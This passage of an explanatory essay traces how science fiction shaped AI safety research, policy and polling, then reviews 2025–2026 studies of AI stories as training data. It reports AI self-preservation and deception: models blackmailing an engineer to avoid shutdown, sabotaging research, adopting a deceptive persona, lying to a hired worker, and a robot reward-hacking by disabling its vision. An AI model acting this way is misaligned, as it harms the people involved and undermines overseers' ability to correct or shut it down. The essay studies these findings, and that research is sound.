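But popular anxiety also helped put the subject on the panel's agenda. Horvitz and Selman noted growing public concern, citing a book and a forthcoming film called *The Singularity Is Near*. Some panellists wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more carefully, and the panel generally supported research on verifying what complex systems might do. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that long-running project back to the panel.

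Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk, that in 2009 the warnings came from outside AI and researchers found them too alarmist. Five years later, many researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear.

Selman's account suggests that researchers had dismissed the warnings mostly because their machines did not work very well. *The Terminator* was as famous in 2014 as it had been in 2009, so if embarrassment about films had been the main obstacle, better machine perception should not have made much difference. Selman's account is one person's recollection, though, and the films may have made the warnings easier to dismiss.

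Published objections support the same conclusion. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey hostile to the sceptics, collects arguments that superintelligence is far off, that nobody understands it well enough to study it, and that other problems matter more. Even sceptics who dismissed "sci-fi-like horrors" objected that they saw no clear path from existing tools to such outcomes. Few academics would admit in print to avoiding a topic because colleagues might laugh, so this evidence would miss some cases. Fiction probably did deter some people, but nobody has shown that it held the field back by much.

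### Accidents instead of uprisings

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described the danger from AI without a machine rebellion. It discussed "accidents", which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. It cited superintelligence with a badly chosen goal as an extreme scenario, but argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively.

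*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the post announcing the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". MIT Technology Review reported that some experts thought speculation about superintelligent software was harming the field, and presented the paper as Google's attempt at a middle way. These objections applied to speculation by philosophers as well as in films.

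The paper's main example is a robot that cleans an office, which could go wrong in five ways:

- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Oversight:** it has to tell rubbish from lost property, but people can check only a few of its decisions.
- **Exploration:** it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
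- **Unfamiliar settings:** it takes habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor.

The vase raises the same problem as the cities in Norbert Wiener's war game, because the designers cannot list everything the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising any change to the room. A simple penalty would also make the robot resist changes that people make. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

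Another idea was to penalise the robot's influence, measured by how many different outcomes it can reliably choose between. By this measure, a robot that can rearrange three books on a shelf has more influence than one that can switch off the power to a million homes. The books can stand in six orders, which is about 2.6 "bits" of influence, while the power can only be on or off, which is one bit. Researchers could find such flaws with small experiments and try to fix them without taking a position on superintelligence.

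Marvin Minsky had already used the word "accidents" alongside old fables in his 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's "True Names". He wrote that the more freedom we give servants to choose their methods, the more we expose ourselves to "accidents and incidents", and his examples included the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. Amodei and colleagues may not have taken the word from Minsky, since engineers use it all the time, but they were describing much the same failure.

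The new wording let people work on safety without believing in a machine takeover. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) say that tying the field to existential risk may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field covers, and make people who doubt the predictions resist safety measures. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. The number of papers per year had grown since 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out. They attribute some of this growth to the spread of deep learning, so the new wording may have had little to do with it.

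The smallest of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight groups included work on machines that accept correction and machines that rewrite their own code, the topics closest to the old fears about control. The rarity of this work may mean that academic researchers neglected it, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out online forums such as LessWrong, where people discussed these topics at length.

### What the word "accident" hides

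*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared the 2016 categories with real failures. In one of them, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator who was supposed to intervene was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

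Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the technical process something went wrong. Under that method, one can identify the fault in Uber's software but not the managers' neglect of their own safety procedures. Raji and Dobbe also object that the word "accident" implies that the designer meant well. A company may know that its product harms people and sell it anyway, because others bear the consequences.

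A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years on a system that used IBM's Watson to recommend treatments. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patients' records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general, and it could not adapt when an important new drug appeared. No doctor trusted it enough to use it on a real patient, and the programme closed. The 2016 paper covers the difficulty of judging a system without enough good feedback, but it is less useful for judging whether the hospital should have bought the system at all.

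David Krueger, who had written about the science fiction trope with Andrew Critch, made a related complaint about how people classify risks to human survival from AI. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), he argued that "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He expected most of the danger to come from ordinary people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit, and he compared this with climate change.

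Several readers replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. This is a fair point about the word, but it does not answer Krueger's objection to sorting every danger into one of two categories. Suppose three companies each want six more months of safety tests, but all release their systems early because each fears losing its customers to the other two. None of them wants a disaster, and all of them can see the danger. Telling each company to be more careful will not help much unless the competition between them also changes.

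Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed a third, "structural" perspective in 2019 to cover problems of this kind. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), Ngo went further and suggested dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Karel Čapek had already dramatised the structural problem in *R.U.R.*, in which the shareholders refuse to stop making robots.

### The people whom fiction attracted

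Fiction may have drawn more people into AI than it drove away. Minsky said that after reading Asimov's "Runaround" in 1942 he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". Musa Giuliano (2020) quotes him in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, and also cites Robert Geraci's report of a visit to the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Science fiction came up in nearly every conversation Geraci had there, usually without his raising it, though few researchers suggested that their work came directly from it.

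This fits the interviews with British researchers in *What AI researchers read*, but both sources cover only people who entered the field and stayed. A visitor to a robotics institute does not meet people who loved Asimov but chose another career, or people who left because friends kept joking about killer robots. We therefore cannot tell whether fiction attracted more people to the field than it deterred.

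Fiction also affected how supporters described the risk. In a 2014 book with Blake Masters, the investor Peter Thiel wrote that strong AI is "like a cosmic lottery ticket" that brings utopia if we win and Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, if we lose. Thiel was evidently not put off by a comparison that might have embarrassed an academic. Musa Giuliano identifies him as the major donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Luke Muehlhauser's Singularity Institute.

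Thiel's lottery has only two outcomes, though, both extreme. Musa Giuliano warns, much as Bostrom did, that relying on fiction can make people concentrate on "too narrow a segment of probability space", but does not measure this effect. A study of thirty years of *New York Times* articles, which Musa Giuliano cites, found that journalists linked AI with science fiction much more often from the early 1990s. The study did not show what their readers came to believe.

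### The Terminator

James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) supplied the standard image of dangerous AI, a metal skeleton with glowing red eyes. In the film, a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, then sends a machine disguised as a man back from 2029 to kill a woman.

Reese explains how this happened in a few lines. The military's new computers were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all", and then Skynet decided that all people were a threat. People had handed over control before the machine turned on them, much as Samuel Butler had feared. Kane (2026) complains that such stories skip how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them, in the introduction to a magazine interview with the historian Jill Lepore, *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*. Cameron did answer that question, but only in a few seconds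 of a film that is mostly about the chase.

The story of machines revolting is a poor guide to at least three kinds of danger. A criminal could misuse an AI system that obeys perfectly. People could gradually come to depend on machines without any revolt. And many ordinary systems could interact badly, as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010. Critch and Russell tried to cover such cases by asking whose actions lead to a harm, whether those people are united, and whether they mean to cause it. They illustrated the answers with short stories, including some about deliberate misuse and unexpected interactions among many systems.

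Older fiction covered these dangers. E. M. Forster described people who die because they cannot repair the machine they depend on, and D. F. Jones described two computers that join forces. People's concerns are narrow because a few films are so famous, and reading more widely in the genre would give them a better list of dangers to consider.

It is less clear that the image led researchers to overlook misuse. In 2009 the AAAI panel discussed how criminals and hostile governments might use AI to study their targets and attack them in secret, and it recommended research before there was evidence of such attacks. Spiegel (2024) argues in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that the public overestimates the danger of an armed AI wiping out humanity and underestimates the harm that existing algorithms do to privacy. Spiegel blames confused concepts, social media and conspiracy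 myths for these misjudgements.

The association with science fiction can also make people take loss of control less seriously. In a comment on Krueger's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described trying to explain that an AI might kill everyone even though its makers did not want it to. His listeners kept assuming he meant that people would deliberately use AI to kill, because that seemed realistic and the alternative was "weird sci-fi stuff". Krueger, by contrast, thought the association kept people from mistaking the concern for a routine engineering problem. These are anecdotes, but they give reason to doubt that *The Terminator* affects everyone's fears in the same way.

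### What surveys have measured

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used a survey experiment to test the influence of films, published in 2018 as *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* They asked Americans about their experience of science fiction and their views on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more likely to oppose the weapons. The researchers also reminded some people of popular culture before asking for their opinions. The reminder strengthened opposition among those who watched a lot of science fiction but had little effect on others.

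Young and Carpenter did not decide who had watched the films, so the first result does not show that films cause opposition. People who already distrust military machines may enjoy films in which they go wrong. The reminder result is better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled who received the reminder. But it shows only that a reminder can bring existing associations to mind, not that a film permanently changed anyone's opinion. Opposing a weapon is also different from expecting AI to take over the world.

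Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain for *"Scary Robots"* (2019). They presented short descriptions of eight common stories about AI. Four were hopeful, such as AI making daily life easier, and four were fearful, such as AI making people obsolete or rising up against them. The researchers asked respondents whether they had heard of each story and how it made them feel.

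Only two of the eight stories, the hopes for an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern, so some hopeful stories worried people more than they pleased them. When asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25%, about 270 people, said it meant robots. They might have got this idea from films, but it might equally have come from news reports illustrated with robots.

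In a survey by Cave and colleagues, the best-known stories were about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. An AI uprising might have ranked first if *The Terminator* had dominated the public's picture of AI. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI developed, and some blamed the power of companies and governments. The survey measured how familiar and frightening each story was, but not where people had heard it.

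Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% of US respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This figure is not comparable with the British results because the country, year and question were all different. It also includes people who were only somewhat concerned, and they may think the threat unlikely.

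The poll also does not show that science fiction made people worried. *The Terminator* was 42 years old by then. Since the British survey, hundreds of millions of people had started using chatbots, and the heads of AI companies had warned of extinction. Even someone who had never seen a film about robots would have had plenty of reasons to answer as most Americans did. To separate these causes, researchers would have to show films to a randomly chosen group and check months later whether its members were more worried than people who had not been shown them.

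### Two presidents and two films

On 4 June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game about nuclear war. The computer, which controls the country's missiles, then tries to launch them for real.

According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot a few days later at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like it could happen. Vessey replied a week later, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

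The order of events and Reagan's question are good evidence that the film influenced policy, but the problem was already known. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned about break-ins in the 1960s, and Jimmy Carter had issued a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977. Kaplan also reports that the film's writers had consulted Ware, so his warning reached the president through the film. The film probably made the government act sooner than it otherwise would have, though nobody can say whether the government would have issued a similar directive without it.

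The directive also covered only one of the film's two dangers. It dealt with outsiders who might intercept messages or get into government computers, but not with whether a computer should control missiles. The film's other danger is a machine that treats a real war as a game to be won, which is very close to Wiener's example from 1960. The military in the film gives the computer control of the missiles because some officers had refused to launch in a test.

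On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI. The Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. In the film, an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and escapes its makers' control. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

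The dates make it unlikely that the film led to the executive order, although some people tell the story that way. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. On 21 July the White House announced safety promises from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. It had published a set of principles for AI in October 2022, and Biden had met experts on the subject in June 2023. Reed also said that Biden had been impressed by other things, including voice-copying software and fake images of himself.

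The order required companies to tell the government about safety tests of their most powerful models. It also covered fraud, discrimination, workers' rights and biological weapons, which Biden didn't need the film to learn about. Reed's remark is decent evidence that the film reinforced a worry Biden already had, but there is no comparable evidence that it changed what the order required.

### How technology leaders read science fiction

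In 2026 some critics argued that fiction had influenced the people who build AI in the wrong way. Lepore's book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August, describes a society in which machines owned by corporations rule people without their consent. Szalai's review, *Rule by automation* (2026), quotes the book's charge that Silicon Valley's billionaires have been "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals". Penguin, the book's publisher, makes the stronger claim in its summary that these people took their ideas "not from science, but from science fiction".

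Lepore's main example is Elon Musk, who has said that Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* influenced him more than any other book. Lepore reads the novel as "an eviscerating indictment of imperialism, the uber-rich and unregulated capitalism" and thinks Musk missed this completely. She blames the decline of the humanities for such misreadings.

Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, developed the argument in October in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He finds it hard to understand how technologists can treat *The Terminator*, or even the film *Her*, as something to aim for. He sees a contradiction when company leaders call AI incredibly dangerous but insist that they must build it as fast as possible. In his view, AI's apparent inevitability results from human choices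 and depends on many people continuing to believe in it. He adds that stories also affect the models, because developers train them on what people have written about AI.

There is some direct evidence that films have influenced products. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with a computer program voiced by Scarlett Johansson. When OpenAI introduced a talking version of ChatGPT in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her". Johansson said that he had asked her the previous year to provide the system's voice and that she had declined. This is better evidence than most claims of influence have, but it concerns how a product sounded and does not show that Altman took his views on governing AI from a film.

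The charge of misreading is weaker. Musk has said that Adams taught him that finding the right question is harder than finding the answer. That idea is in the novel, in which a giant computer works for millions of years on the meaning of life and answers "42", but nobody knows what the question was. Lepore is right that Adams also mocked the rich, but a reader can take one lesson from a book without taking all of them. Finn's own account includes researchers who chuckle nervously when they joke about creating Skynet, so they have probably understood that The Terminator is a warning.

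Szalai raises a better objection, that Musk may not care what Adams meant. She asks whether close reading would really save technology leaders, "and therefore us", from disaster. An executive can understand a warning and still build the machine, either for the money or because a less careful rival might build it first, a motive C. Maxwell Cade described in 1966. Studying Forster would not remove either motive, but a law that applied to every company might.

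Lepore also treats a century of fiction as warnings that the builders should have heeded, but Forster's readers would still need evidence from real machines before acting on his story. Lepore and Finn are more convincing when they deny that the future they fear is inevitable, because that claim does not depend on anyone having misread a book. If companies build dangerous systems mainly because they expect their rivals to, an agreement binding all of them could change what they build.

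## Stories about AI as training data, 2025 and 2026

Stories can now affect language models directly, because the models are trained on them. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, which includes *I, Robot*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and decades of argument about machines that turn on people. Until recently, a story could affect a machine only through a person who read it and then built or regulated something.

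The influence of stories is also easier to study in AI models than in people, because researchers can train the same model twice, with and without a certain kind of text, and compare the results. There is no such way to test whether Alan Turing would still have expected machines to take control if he had never read *Erewhon*.

### How a model learns a part

After pretraining, developers train the model further to give helpful and harmless answers. The result is something like a character called "the assistant", whose lines the model predicts. In situations this further training doesn't cover, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how "an AI" tends to behave.

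Suppose a model is trained on a hundred passages in which people are about to switch off an AI, and the AI resists in seventy of them (the numbers are invented). If its further training consists of friendly chats about recipes and homework, little in those chats would change its prediction that an AI facing shutdown usually resists. Users would not notice this until somebody gave the model control of something and threatened to turn it off.

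A model can learn to imitate a character from descriptions, without examples of the character's behavior. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

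In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He argued that a powerful model that learns to predict blog posts about AIs with bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He called this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Turner had noticed that much of the bad behaviour researchers were finding closely matched what people had predicted online. The same match would appear if the predictions were simply right, or if researchers found only the behaviour they were looking for. He told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

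The best early example of a working system imitating an AI character from its training data came from research, not fiction. Anthropic reported that during training, its Claude 4 model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own experiments. This probably happened because the model had trained on transcripts of those experiments that Anthropic had published.

The evidence about fiction was weaker. Turner had pointed to a passage about HAL 9000 that ranked as the strongest influence on a model's answer about self-preservation. A reader replied that, judging by the second-ranked passage, the model would have understood self-preservation without HAL.

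### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four language models trained on different text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on at least 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most documents about AI and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% new documents written by other AI models, with a different set for each. In one set, AIs in difficult situations behave badly, and in the other they behave well. The new documents took the form of news reports, research papers, lectures, science fiction passages and film summaries.

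The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the goals the developers want or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The new documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the models had learned anything more general.

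The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. For the last column, the researchers gave all four models the same further training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% | 28% |
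| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to the held-out questions and persisted after further training. The researchers had written the documents to match the covered questions, which partly explains the 9% on those questions. The 6% on the held-out questions is harder to explain this way, although they were also about AI safety.

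The bad examples are the more direct test of Turner's fear, and their effect was small. They raised the rate at which the model chose the bad option from 45% to 51%, about what choosing at random would produce. They made no difference on the held-out questions. After further training, the model exposed to them chose the bad option less often than the model trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

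Bad examples did more harm when the researchers added them only in the last 1% or so of the training that precedes the assistant stage. The rate rose to 74% on the covered questions and 68% on the held-out ones. After further training, the rates were 43% and 38%, compared with 34% and 31% for the model trained on ordinary text. Concentrating bad examples near the end can therefore have a lasting effect. But most science fiction is scattered through a model's training text, which is closer to the case where the effect disappeared.

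The fall from 45% to 31% may well show that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse, but it does not show that fiction is responsible. The filter removed any document that mentioned Skynet or HAL 9000, but also any that mentioned OpenAI, "large language model" or "transformer", a common type of neural network. Technical terms such as "machine learning" were among its most frequent triggers. The filter flagged about 9% of the documents, including a news report about a public meeting on military ethics. To isolate the effect of fiction, the researchers would have had to remove only the fiction.

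The researchers tested fiction separately as a source of good examples. One set of stories rewrote out-of-copyright books to include AI characters, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Another followed a virtuous character through many places and periods. Both helped much less than the documents that described AIs in dangerous situations. The researchers think this is because most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery. The documents about dangerous situations also resembled the test much more closely than the stories did.

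These models were all small by the standards of 2026, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well over a long task. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Favourable stories about AI also didn't protect the models from the effects of later training on subtly harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, which made all four behave badly in unrelated conversations too.

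### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published a test that places a model in a fictional scenario, with a job to do and access to a company's email. The model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, and other companies' models also resorted to blackmail.

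*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical version of that post, examined the cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model could not use tools such as email. The researchers concluded that this training did not prepare the model for the test, so it treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continued the story.

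Their best evidence for this came from a related test, in which an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Safety training had evidently tied good behaviour to the character of Claude, and less of it carried over to other characters. The model still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

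The rival explanation is that staying switched on is an instrumental goal, which a capable system could work out for itself. This does not predict the effect of the name, because an AI has the same reason to stay on whatever it is called. But both explanations could be partly right. Models that chose blackmail often wrote that a shutdown would stop them from doing their job. This is the instrumental argument, which they may have learned from human writing about AI.

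Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change what the model expected of AIs. They trained a model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that follow Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's written account of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a larger experiment, they combined stories with other documents about the constitution, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

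That fall can't be credited to either set of texts alone. In another comparison, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to the constitution documents, and misbehaviour fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. A misbehaviour rate of 30%, for example, would fall to between 10% and 23%. Many of these stories showed a character handling ordinary difficult conversations, with narration that explained what it was thinking and why. The researchers were unsure whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

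Anthropic's stories did better than the rewritten classics that Tice and colleagues used. Anthropic also used larger models and a different test, and its stories explained the characters' reasons, so the difference could have several causes. Tice and colleagues thought their models might have been too small to apply lessons from everyday fiction to dangerous situations.

Other kinds of training data also reduced misbehaviour, some more efficiently than stories. Training on 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down temptations like those in the tests lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got a similar result from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a person facing a moral dilemma. Like the stories, these conversations give reasons for good behaviour.

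Since Claude Haiku 4.5, every Claude model has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. The scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weak evidence, because Anthropic trained both models on situations that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no training on situations like the test.

### Did science fiction cause it?

The technical post says that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. The public version names pretraining and gaps in later training as causes, but not science fiction. The press was less cautious, and two outlets put the claim in their headlines: Ars Technica in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) and The Next Web in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

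Anthropic had encouraged this reading with its statement, quoted in both articles, that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". But internet text also includes news, forum arguments and papers by safety researchers, so the headlines were narrower than Anthropic's claim. The Next Web also reported that the characters in the new stories faced the same sort of trap as Claude, although the researchers had stressed that the stories were not about blackmail. Its article does later call the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete.

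The success of the new stories does not settle whether science fiction caused the model's behavior, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause, as aspirin relieves headaches that a lack of aspirin did not cause. A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on science fiction, and neither Anthropic nor Tice's team ran one. For now, it is reasonable to believe that the model was imitating a role it had learned from text and that some of that text was fiction, though how much is unknown.

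AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the effect is minor. The project's members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs turn against people, and some readers had told them that publishing it might help bring that about. They replied that later training matters far more than pretraining. Claude, for example, seems to share its maker's interest in animal rights, although most people who write online care less about the subject.

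They also discussed an earlier experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude cheats at its tasks. The model then cheated more, but fairly simple further training removed most of the effect.

The 2026 experiments support part of this argument. Anthropic also concluded that later training largely determines behaviour in the situations it covers. But the blackmail occurred in a situation it did not cover, and developers cannot cover every situation in advance. Good early training also had lasting benefits. The models that Kutasov and colleagues had trained on constitution documents kept their lead when all the models were trained further for harmlessness.

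AI Futures Project has better support for its claim that any single story is "a drop in the ocean", and novelists have little reason to feel guilty about writing one more story of a robot revolt. A 5,000-word short story is roughly 7,000 tokens, which would be about one part in 80 million of Tice's training text. The researchers added billions of tokens to get their results.

Turner agreed that people should not censor themselves, and added a note to his post urging readers to "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". Developers could leave some of the text out of the training data, label it so that the model learns to treat it as a bad example, or add better examples. But a model trained without any text about deceptive AIs would be less useful to researchers who want help detecting them.

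One of Turner's readers argued that writing about dangerous AI would have been a mistake only if ordinary human writing was safe to train on and adding warnings about AI made it unsafe. If ordinary writing can also produce dangerous models, people need the warnings to find that out. And after *2001* came out, a collection of human writing with no rogue AI in it was no longer available.

### Machines that judge other machines

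In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) found that models disapproved of what fictional AIs do, the opposite of what we might expect if models learn to imitate those AIs. They asked a language model to recall decisions that machines make in 824 works and to write alternatives to each. Most of the works were fiction, but 95 were scientific books. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was one of the six works behind the questions in the main test.

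Three people marked the possible decisions as desirable or undesirable, and the researchers kept the 189 on which all three agreed. The fictional machines' own decisions matched human judgement 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched it 79.4% of the time without written rules and 95.8% with the best set of rules, an amended version of Asimov's Three Laws.

The low score for fictional machines mostly reflects what makes a good plot. The two Gemini scores are not strictly comparable, because when the model was given rules, it had to judge whether a decision broke them, which is easier than judging whether the decision was desirable. A model wrote the questions from memory, which was sometimes wrong. In one, Skynet attacks humanity to protect the planet, which is not its motive in the film.

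More importantly, Gemini was judging decisions, not making them, and a model can judge well but still act badly. In the blackmail test, models that would probably have judged HAL's decisions correctly still threatened the engineer, often after noting that their plan "could be considered blackmail".

Sermanet and colleagues overlooked this gap when they suggested that their results challenge Bostrom's claim that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal. They argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would have the common sense not to turn people into paperclips. But their test shows only that a model can recognise what people want, which Bostrom never denied.

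They also had a model sort the reasons for bad decisions in 783 of the works. Misinterpreted orders were the most common reason, at 14.8%, while self-preservation accounted for only 5.1%. This is some evidence against the idea that fiction mainly teaches machines to protect themselves. But a model in the blackmail test faces being switched off, so the relevant evidence is how fictional AIs behave in that situation, which the researchers did not report.

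### Improvisation with an email account

A month before Anthropic published its explanation, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* argued that tales of scheming machines reveal more about people than about language models. It traced two popular anecdotes back to the original experiments. In one, told by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and lied about having a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers had told it to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and prompted it when it lost track.

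In the other, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it did not want to be shut down. In the transcripts the essay examined, researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and given it an email explaining how to copy itself. Hinton said he had relied on a different report, about Claude 4. The essay calls chatbots "improv machines" that accept whatever scene people give them.

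It also argues that they cannot want to survive. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that a machine would care about its survival only if it had to keep itself going, as an animal does. A chatbot's words have no effect on whether it continues to exist. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejected the idea that any intelligent system will seek power to reach its goal, since a person fetching coffee doesn't first try to acquire all the world's resources.

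The later experiments support the essay's description of what models do. A model that behaves worse under another name and better after reading about kind AIs looks a lot like an improviser. The experiments don't show that models want anything, and Di Paolo may be right that none do.

They count against the essay's conclusion, though, that there is no reason to fear AIs that trick or destroy us to avoid shutdown, unless "we tell them to". Anthropic's researchers gave the model a goal and an opportunity, but they did not tell it to blackmail anyone. By their account, the blackmail came from its training. The person being blackmailed also has little reason to care whether the blackmailer is sincere. Mitchell made a similar point in the essay, warning that a system with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

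Stories about artificial agents may have begun as stories about people, but a model trained on them can act them out. Developers therefore need to check a model's training data as well as its instructions, and reading through the data may not be enough. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in the summer of 2026, the AI researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on harmless details about an unnamed person, such as a favourite composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him, although the training text would have passed a thorough safety check.
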